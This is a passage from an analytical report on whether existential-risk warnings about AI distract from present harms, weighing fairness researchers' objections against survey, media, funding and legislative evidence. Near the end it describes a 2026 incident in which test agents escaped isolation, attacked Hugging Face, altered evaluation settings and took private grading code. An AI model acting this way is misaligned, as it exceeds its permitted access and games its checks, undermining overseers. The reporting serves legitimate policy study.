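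They gave two main reasons for dismissing the risk of extinction. One was that language models have no understanding of what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give a stock answer to any question. On this view, people supply the intelligence when they interpret the output.

Hanna and Bender's other reason was the quality of the evidence. They called many publications from corporate labs and industry-funded academics "junk science", saying that other researchers could not reproduce the results and that the tests did not measure what they were supposed to. They cited a paper in which Microsoft researchers reported signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. They also cited OpenAI's report that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, and objected that nobody outside OpenAI could test this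 without seeing the data.

The claim that language models cannot reason does not hold for the models released since then. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, but it does not support Hanna and Bender's conclusion. If outsiders cannot examine a system properly, they can neither confirm nor rule out that it has dangerous abilities. Secrecy is a good reason to demand access, including for safety researchers outside the companies.

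Hanna and Bender mostly urged policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research, including work by social scientists, on the harms of AI and of handing authority to automated systems. They did not propose particular laws, but they dismissed the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023 as "toothless".

Bender and Hanna have not softened their position since. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and they responded in a May 2026 episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. They presented the panel as the latest step in the senator's "descent into doomerism".

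### Gebru's interviews in the autumn of 2026

By that autumn the warnings had reached the White House. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and technology executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among those beside him at the announcement. Gebru attacked both the agreement and the warnings in a series of interviews. Her main charge, which WIRED put in a headline, was that all the doom talk is "meant to distract us".

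She thinks the companies want to distract people from products that don't work reliably. She told Democracy Now! that executives were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them.

The fullest of the interviews is with Gebru, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), from 澎湃新闻, a Chinese news site known in English as The Paper. She discussed the incident in July 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gebru said OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security holes and then tested them without properly isolating the test environment, so the models did what they had been trained to do. She thought it absurd to call this a super-powerful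 AI out of control when the company had neglected basic security.

She blames people, as fairness researchers usually do. Her account does not fully address the concerns of safety researchers, who also worry about systems that pursue what they learned in training in ways their operators did not intend. An accident can result partly from people isolating a system carelessly and partly from the system's capabilities.

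The Paper also asked Gebru about a report that the American military had nearly boarded an ordinary merchant ship after an AI system wrongly identified it as carrying nuclear material, before an officer caught the mistake. Gebru replied that talk of a "machine god" encourages people to trust such systems when lives are at stake. She wanted companies to be held responsible for misleading marketing and for selling error-prone products for unsuitable uses. She also said that users who act on unverified output should share responsibility, and that no such system should be used in military decisions without thorough testing.

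She also wanted audits, preferably by experienced cybersecurity specialists who do not share the safety community's ideas about risk. Asked about Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, she doubted that they would be independent. She objected in particular to METR, a nonprofit that had examined the Hugging Face incident, saying it had received money from the same circle of donors as Anthropic. She named Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. Shared donors are a reasonable cause for suspicion, but they do not prove that METR got anything wrong.

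Gebru told The Paper that she favored enough time for testing, but that "slowing down AI" assumes there is only one kind of AI to build, the giant model trained on huge amounts of data. She had made nearly the same argument against the pause letter in 2023. She proposes instead that many small organizations build small models for particular tasks. She gave Satyanarayana the example of Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that makes language-revival tools on a small budget.

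Gebru also made more sweeping remarks. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said she had been telling journalists, "Magical machine gods don't exist." When The Paper asked her about researchers who had left AI labs and warned that models were improving themselves, she said she did not believe anyone from those companies. She said that if they had something to show, they should publish it with data and code so that other scientists could check it. This is a sensible standard for a technical claim, but someone who has resigned can hardly publish a former employer's data. It is also the wrong standard for a claim like Coxon's about what his colleagues privately believed, which colleagues could and did confirm.

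Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. She said he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Musk was ranking dangers by whether anyone would survive, while Gebru was thinking about a disaster already under way, so agreeing on the facts would not settle their disagreement.

### Where the two sides ask for the same things

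Fairness researchers who object to the warnings do not object to regulation. Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, counted Gebru among the many people calling for urgent rules. Several demands in their replies also appear in the warnings, especially the pause letter.

| Demand | Fairness researchers' replies | Public warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosure of training data and model design; labels on synthetic media | Watermarks on synthetic media (pause letter) |
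| Audits | Audits independent of the companies and their donors | Outside auditors to check shared safety rules (pause letter) |
| Liability | Companies answerable for what their products put out | Legal liability for harm done by AI (pause letter) |
| Labor protection | An end to the exploitation of data workers | No demand |
| Licensing | No license by name, but thorough testing before high-stakes use | No license by name, but no superintelligence until two conditions hold (superintelligence statement) |
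| A pause | No demand, though Gebru wants time for testing | Six months (pause letter); perhaps a temporary ban (Coxon) |
| Public consent | A say for the people affected; a democratic majority for building such systems | "Strong public buy-in" (superintelligence statement) |

The two sides are closest on audits and liability. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Miles Brundage used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, and left to found a nonprofit that promotes such audits. He wants auditors to examine whole organizations as well as individual models, which would cover the kind of security practices Gebru thought OpenAI had neglected.

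The containment failures of 2026 led to another shared demand, for mandatory incident reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, called for it, arguing that voluntary reports from the companies had "proven insufficient." People need to know what happened in the Hugging Face break-in whether they blame it on bad security or on a system nobody fully controlled.

There is less agreement about who should regulate AI. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed Google's plan for an industry-based body to govern the most advanced AI, overseen by a federal agency. The plan is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Google would apply existing laws to less capable systems in wide use. Gebru also wants companies held to existing laws, but she would be unlikely to accept an industry body for the most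 powerful systems, because she thinks self-regulation is what the companies wanted all along.

The two sides can also use the same word for different aims. Labels on synthetic media would help a reader spot a fake, but they would not tell an artist whether a company had trained a model on her work, and only the replies ask for disclosure that would. The two sides also differ on licensing, though hardly anyone on either list uses the word. The superintelligence statement would restrict what developers may build, while Gebru would restrict where people may use it.

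The lists differ most over measures that make sense only if the extreme risk is real. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence" as they criminalize building nuclear bombs. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would lose nothing directly from such a ban, but passing it would take lawmakers' time and lend official support to what Gebru regards as the companies' marketing.

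### How fairness researchers differ among themselves

AI ethics researchers disagree about existential risk, though outsiders often treat them as a single camp that rejects it. Hanna, Bender and Gebru reject it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan held that the risk might be real but that the extinction statement framed it badly, because it emphasized rogue machines over the people who control them and made a distant danger sound as urgent as a war.

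Others want work on both present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, signed the FAccT statement. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) credits her as the architect of the Biden administration's "AI Bill of Rights", a framework for regulating AI. According to VentureBeat, when she shared the statement, she cited a working group's view that both the neglected harms of the present and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserved urgent attention.

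Krueger, who came from the safety side, also supported both causes. He signed the FAccT statement, and in 2026 he told Democracy Now! about advanced AI, "We just don't know how to build it safely."

These are the views of a few prominent people, and the 250 signatures don't show how many fairness researchers share each of them. The differences matter less for policy than the tone of the replies suggests. Nelson and Bender could support the same law on training data without agreeing about the risk of extinction. But they would have to settle that question before agreeing on a ban on superintelligence, or on how much public money should go to preventing loss of control.

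### The four objections in the replies

Together, the replies make four objections to the warnings. One, the distraction objection, is that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or lawmaking time away from present harms. Another, the speculation objection, is that the evidence for a catastrophe is too weak to act on, which is what Hanna and Bender meant by "junk science".

The self-interest objection is that the warnings serve AI companies by advertising their products, shifting blame onto machines and helping the companies write their own rules. The narrow-voices charge is that the warnings reflect the standing and fears of a small, privileged group. Gebru told Duran bluntly that billionaires worry about the end of the world because they are too privileged to imagine anything else threatening them.

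Each objection needs its own evidence. A warning can be true even if it helps a company's share price or comes from a narrow group of people. Even a real danger can take up so much attention that other problems are neglected. Only the objection that the warnings are speculative bears directly on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. It also affects how much the distraction objection matters, because time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted.

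## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the most common complaint they heard about the statement was that it distracted people from the harms AI was already causing. The editors of *Nature* made the same complaint in June 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line to dispute it.

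That October, Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades study, objected to people calling hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones, arguing that "it shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

### How the distraction is supposed to work

The argument is that public attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and that warnings about extinction take up a larger share of them, so present harms get less than they otherwise would.

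It is hard to check whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the pause letter. If Congress holds more hearings on biased hiring software than before, it might have held even more without the warnings. If it holds fewer, the cause could be an election. The warnings could also have drawn attention away from topics unrelated to AI, since a newspaper that makes room for a story on extinction may drop one about a new phone.

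Buolamwini's sentence covers money and lawmaking, and other critics add public attention. If the warnings distract the public, people who hear about extinction would worry less about discrimination or fraud, and journalists would write less about those harms. If the warnings divert money, foundations that paid for fairness research would be cutting their grants or moving them to safety research. If the warnings use up lawmakers' time, bills on present harms would stall while legislatures work on catastrophes. A legislature that keeps passing laws on deepfakes but none on extinction is evidence against the claim about lawmakers' time, but not evidence either way about foundations.

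In Buolamwini's view, people can die when attention shifts away from present harms. In *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Strickland asked her about superintelligence, and she answered that the "x-risk" she worried about was the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She included deaths from autonomous weapons and the slower deaths of people cut off by AI systems from health care, housing and work.

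### What happens when people read about extinction

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

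Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

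The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
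|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024: 3,000 Americans | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024: same participants | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024: 4,800 Americans | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024: same participants | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024: same participants | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
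| June 2024: same participants | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The only effect that clearly falls below that threshold is an increase in concern about immediate harms, and the increase was smaller when they repeated the test in June.

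One result suggests that talk of extinction may distract from present harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the larger June experiment, so it was probably chance. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so there is a small possibility that British readers react differently.

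Participants in every group, including those who had read about the end of humanity, also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Sympathy for people who fear extinction does not seem to have led Hoes to this result. When she announced the paper, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase and points out that any bias she had was against their view.

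The experiments still test only part of the claim. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the public has been hearing these warnings for years. The distraction claim also assumes that attention is limited, but participants could rate every risk highly. Someone who becomes more afraid of extinction does not have to rate job losses lower. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings, which force a choice, but in their article they test the claim with the ratings.

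A newspaper may also run a story about extinction in place of one about a wrongful arrest, so that readers never learn of the arrest. An experiment that compares extinction headlines with no headlines cannot detect this loss. Hoes kept her claim within her findings, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

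### What the press covered and what people searched for

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and sort the harms described in English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, 7.2% raised existential risks. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0%, privacy in 13.6%, and economic risks such as lost jobs in about a quarter. Environmental damage came up in only 1.9%.

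These figures make it hard to argue that extinction crowded everything else out of the news. But they are shares for the whole period, so they cannot show whether stories about discrimination became rarer after the spring of 2023. GPT-4o's sorting also matched human readers' only moderately, and paywalls excluded many articles, probably including many from large newspapers. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risks in 9.1% of these articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that American outlets' coverage of discrimination and toxic output varied with their political leaning.

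*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies for its comparison over time on an analysis that Grunewald wrote in late 2023. The analysis compares the months before and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all came within ten weeks. Its first readers were effective altruists, whose movement tries to calculate how to do the most good and has paid for much of AI safety research. Grunewald worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the safety side.

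Grunewald found that Google searches for most fairness researchers, their organizations and their subjects held steady or rose. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased. Fairness researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal and a prominent industry critic, each had a sudden jump in followers around that time.

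The obvious explanation is that ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI, so Grunewald used a statistical model to try to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies) in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League. It also went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a slight fall in searches for "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were too small to tell apart from zero.

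The model assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald conceded that this assumption is false. The results on copyright and "AI ethics" are also what a critic would expect. Still, if the warnings had pushed fairness researchers out of public view, their names should have become less popular as search terms, and for the most part they did not.

### Whether officials are easier to distract

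Critics of the warnings can accept all of this and still reasonably object that, although a newspaper reader can worry about two things at once, a summit has a fixed number of sessions and a senator's staff can prepare only so many briefings. The small group of people who set those agendas may also respond to famous scientists and well-funded advocates in ways that the public does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

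Extreme risks pushed present harms aside most clearly on the agenda of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables about risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. The organizers said that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. That division is reasonable as long as someone does take up present harms.

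*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, describes a more direct channel of influence. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, the main AI safety funder, placed technology adviser Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows that people worried about extreme risks had access to an important office, but not what Katz advised or that Heinrich neglected present harms because of him.

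The British House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but considered it less likely than harms such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

### What lawmakers worked on

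Policy is a better test than summit agendas because it affects people directly. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden issued a long executive order on AI. It covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as the most powerful models, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump's administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election. According to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the administration described them as barriers to innovation, a reason unrelated to extinction.

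In American states, bills on one kind of AI risk have not had to displace bills on another, because the total has grown. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 state bills on AI in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Few of the laws concerned catastrophes. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on deepfakes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that governments have a duty to regulate existential risk, criticizes other states' laws for dealing mostly with privacy, deepfakes, transparency, discrimination and accountability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, the frameworks that states passed most often in 2025 concerned health care, chatbots and measures to protect innovation.

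Neither the California case nor the growth in bills proves that warnings about extinction draw no attention away from present harms. A vetoed bill still takes up hearings and staff time, and there might have been even more laws on discrimination without the warnings. But legislatures are far from ignoring present harms to focus on extinction.

Migineishvili and colleagues come closest to observing officials' priorities directly. They checked which risks were mentioned in the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Of these reports, 61% mentioned unfair discrimination and 50% mentioned AI working less well for some groups than for others. None mentioned the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. By contrast, 48% of papers in human-computer interaction and related fields mentioned that risk, and 17% mentioned unequal performance.

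If anything drew attention away from AI's risks in these reports, it was enthusiasm for its benefits. The committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks in every sector, and in agriculture they mentioned no risks at all. Nineteen of the 35 outside participants in New Jersey's committee came from companies. A count of mentions is a weak measure of how seriously a committee took a risk, and Migineishvili and colleagues did not compare reports from before and after 2023. Even so, talk of extinction seems unlikely to have dominated the committees' agendas, since loss of control never appeared on them.

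Evidence from federal documents is less reassuring. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 laws, bills, orders and other documents from 2020 to January 2026, which the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sorted by risk. Governance failures, system security and reliability received more attention than most economic and social harms, and environmental damage received very little. Finance and health care received less coverage than their vulnerability, as rated by 272 surveyed experts, would suggest.

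Newer and more speculative dangers, such as harmful interactions among many AI systems, also got little attention, so this pattern may not be the effect Buolamwini described. The subjects that got the most attention were mostly ones that would interest a government with no fear of extinction, such as protecting its computers from attack. Hung and colleagues also warn that their collection leaves out general laws. For example, a bank that uses AI to refuse loans to Black customers breaks civil rights law, even if no document about AI mentions banks.

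Fairness researchers suffered their most serious setback in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in the states. Colorado passed the best-known law of this kind in 2024, but its legislators cut it back severely in 2026, before it could become a model for other states.

Rules against catastrophic risks did not take its place. If they had, the distraction claim would have a strong case. California and New York had passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the most advanced models to assess critical risks and report serious incidents, and by July 2026 only Illinois was about to pass a similar law. The 109 new state AI laws also addressed other present harms, with 14 on companion chatbots and several on health insurers' use of AI and on algorithmic pricing.

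Brennen suggests that pressure from Washington was a more likely influence. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but said that rules on child safety and data centers should be left alone. States then passed many laws on those two subjects. The timing is consistent with Brennen's explanation, although Brennen notes that both subjects would have drawn interest anyway.

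His count ends two months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. If lawmakers give extinction higher priority after that, evidence from earlier years will not reliably predict which issues they drop.

### Where the money went

Grunewald also looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of fairness research. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, but did not say how soon they would spend it.

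Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so decisions made in August 2023 may reflect their views from before the warnings. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for a few well-known organizations, but they do not cover lesser-known researchers or what has happened since.

Loi and colleagues base their case on the $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research, far more than any of the grants to fairness groups. The gap may well be unfair, and it helps explain why fairness researchers feel at a disadvantage. But it supports the distraction claim only if the donors would otherwise have spent some of the money on present harms from AI.

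Donors who fund work on AI risk might otherwise have spent the money on something other than fairness research. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) notes that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view favors moving resources away from problems such as global poverty. It also quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why effective altruists would buy "anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If donors like these moved their money because of warnings about AI, people at risk of malaria may have lost more than fairness researchers did. That would still be a grave harm caused by the warnings, but a different one from the harm Buolamwini described.

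Money from governments and companies is harder to trace. A public agency with one budget for AI research might have to choose between funding a study of biased hiring and a study of loss of control over AI, a choice that two private foundations with different donors don't face.

### Whether work on one problem helps with the other

Swoboda and colleagues tried to formalize the distraction argument so they could test each part. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write bills about AI that does not exist yet. For each supposed effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

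They found most of the links weak. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. Executives are prominent in policy debates because they are rich and powerful, and tobacco and energy executives became so while playing down risks. Companies still react to present problems that embarrass them. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. On lawmaking, they cite Newsom's veto and Biden's executive order.

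Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but conceded that some distraction could happen. In their example of the two aims competing, someone worried about bias might spend a budget on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might think does nothing to prevent extinction.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, but anyone can check its arguments. A bigger problem is that the paper criticizes a more ambitious version of the argument than Buolamwini's. Hers requires only that resources are limited and that some of them moved. It doesn't depend on the points about investment and executives. Swoboda and colleagues also expect critics to prove causation, yet they rely on Grunewald's data, which cannot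 prove causation either, to suggest that concern about extinction may increase attention to other harms.

Brauner and Chan gave a more practical reply, arguing that present harms and a possible catastrophe share some causes. One is that developers do not know how to make a system do exactly what they intend. Their example is a program that was supposed to direct care to the sickest patients in American hospitals. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Rewarding a cleaning robot for seeing no mess is the same kind of mistake, because the robot could earn the reward by not looking.

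The other shared cause is competition without accountability. Microsoft rushed to release a chatbot that threatened its users, and the Dutch tax authority relied on automated risk profiles that helped push tens of thousands of families into poverty over fraud they had not committed. Brauner and Chan proposed four measures that could help with both present harms and extinction risk: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects.

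The argument works well for audits, which fairness researchers also want, but less well for research. The hospital program's designers could fix the program by choosing a better measure of need, but that would teach them little about controlling a system that resists correction. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, but their examples do not show how often.

Loi and colleagues think the partnership fails for a deeper reason. Many longtermists weigh an outcome by multiplying its probability by its value. When they count everyone who might ever live, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. The calculation does not include rights or dignity. Loi and colleagues argue that present harms would always come second in a partnership on these terms, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

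This is a fair objection to anyone who acts only on that reasoning, but few of the pause letter's signers seem to have done so, judging by those Struckman and Kupiec interviewed. Fear of extinction also doesn't require longtermism. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. But by this calculation too, extinction outweighs almost any present harm, so dropping longtermism would not bring the two sides much closer.

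Even someone who considers extinction the greater danger may have reason to spend the next dollar on present harms. If safety researchers already have more money than good projects, for example, a small grant that would expose a faulty welfare system may do more good. Neither side has put much effort into estimating what an extra dollar, or an extra hour of a senator's time, would achieve on each problem.

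Grunewald came to think the argument about distraction was not worth having, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. Those who share Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction could grant that the warnings draw some attention from present harms and still think them justified.

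## Whether loss of control is too speculative to act on

Hinton's 10% is a personal estimate, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. Several prominent fairness researchers conclude that loss of control is too speculative to make laws about. Some point to the lack of evidence, some doubt that AI works well enough to escape anyone's control, and some say talk of runaway machines distracts from the responsibility of the people who built them. Events in 2026 have weakened the arguments about evidence and capability, but the argument about responsibility remains strong.

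### What Janet Haven told the Senate

In December 2023 the US Senate held a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". One of the speakers was Janet Haven, the head of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) compared AI's existential threat with nuclear war. Politicians who tried to prevent a nuclear apocalypse had clear evidence of what the weapons do to people and societies, she wrote, but "no equivalent real world evidence" justified giving the threat from AI lawmakers' undivided attention.

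She also called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Her examples of mere thought experiments included a sentient superintelligence that people cannot control and a very powerful machine that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure.

Haven thought the possibility of a doomsday scenario was worth taking into account, but objected to Congress focusing on it exclusively, or even primarily, while AI was hurting people in other ways. She wanted compulsory testing and reporting, partly because they would also reveal new dangers. Researchers had already learned by testing a model how it might help someone make new poisons. She also wanted people to remain free not to use a system that failed its tests, an option she called irreplaceable for anyone worried about AI's existential threat.

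Her comparison with nuclear weapons proves less than it seems to. Nobody has seen a nuclear war destroy civilization, so officials after 1945 had to infer what thousands of bombs would do from what one bomb did to one city. A fair comparison would depend on whether similar evidence exists for parts of the AI danger.

The charge that the danger is unfalsifiable has the same weakness. People can test predictions about the steps that would lead to extinction, even though they can't test extinction itself. For example, Hinton predicted that a capable system would seek more control than anyone had given it.

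### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), adds that on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

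In 2023, Haven could reasonably call a machine that hunts for weaknesses in other people's systems a thought experiment. Three years later, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were far from all-powerful, and Hugging Face is less critical than a power grid, but lawmakers now have a real incident to consider as well as hypothetical ones. Even Gebru, who distrusts METR, does not dispute that the break-in took place.

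In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) drew two lessons from that summer's reports about AI: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." The second is easier to defend, because a company that cannot keep its own agents inside a test needs outside supervision whether or not AI threatens human extinction.

### Whether AI works well enough to be dangerous

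Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made the argument about capability most fully in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a paper presented at FAccT. They argued that people who debate the dangers of AI usually take for granted that it works. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they picked out 283 between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and someone had reported harm.

Some of the failures they describe are severe. Michigan's MiDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating on English exams and classed 97% of 58,459 tests as suspicious. The government lacked the expertise to check the results but began canceling visas anyway. Other products are meant to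 do something impossible, such as detect criminality from a person's face.

Raji and her co-authors called the fear of losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature". They wrote that for anyone who thinks AI will work too well, it is "a necessary precondition that it works at all". They borrowed the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the industry's own exaggerations, and accused fairness researchers of it too. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can predict who will do the job well.

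Gebru was still making this argument in the autumn of 2026. She told The Paper that the underlying models still repeat things without understanding them, whatever companies have added since GPT-3.

A few weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

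Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the proof is not evidence of what Claude can do entirely alone. Still, it is very hard to reconcile with the view that such systems do not work. Hanna and Bender had complained that outsiders could not check the companies' results, but outsiders can check this one without trusting Anthropic. Claude also could not have parroted the proof, because nobody had written it before. Even if Claude does not understand mathematics, a system can be hard to control without understanding anything.

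Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells a thought experiment credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Claude later proved the hypothesis without taking over any resources. This counts a little against the idea that any hard goal will make a capable machine grab resources, although Minsky had in mind a far more powerful machine with nobody guiding it. The agents of July 2026 fit his story better, because they had a limited task and broke into another company for information that might help with it.

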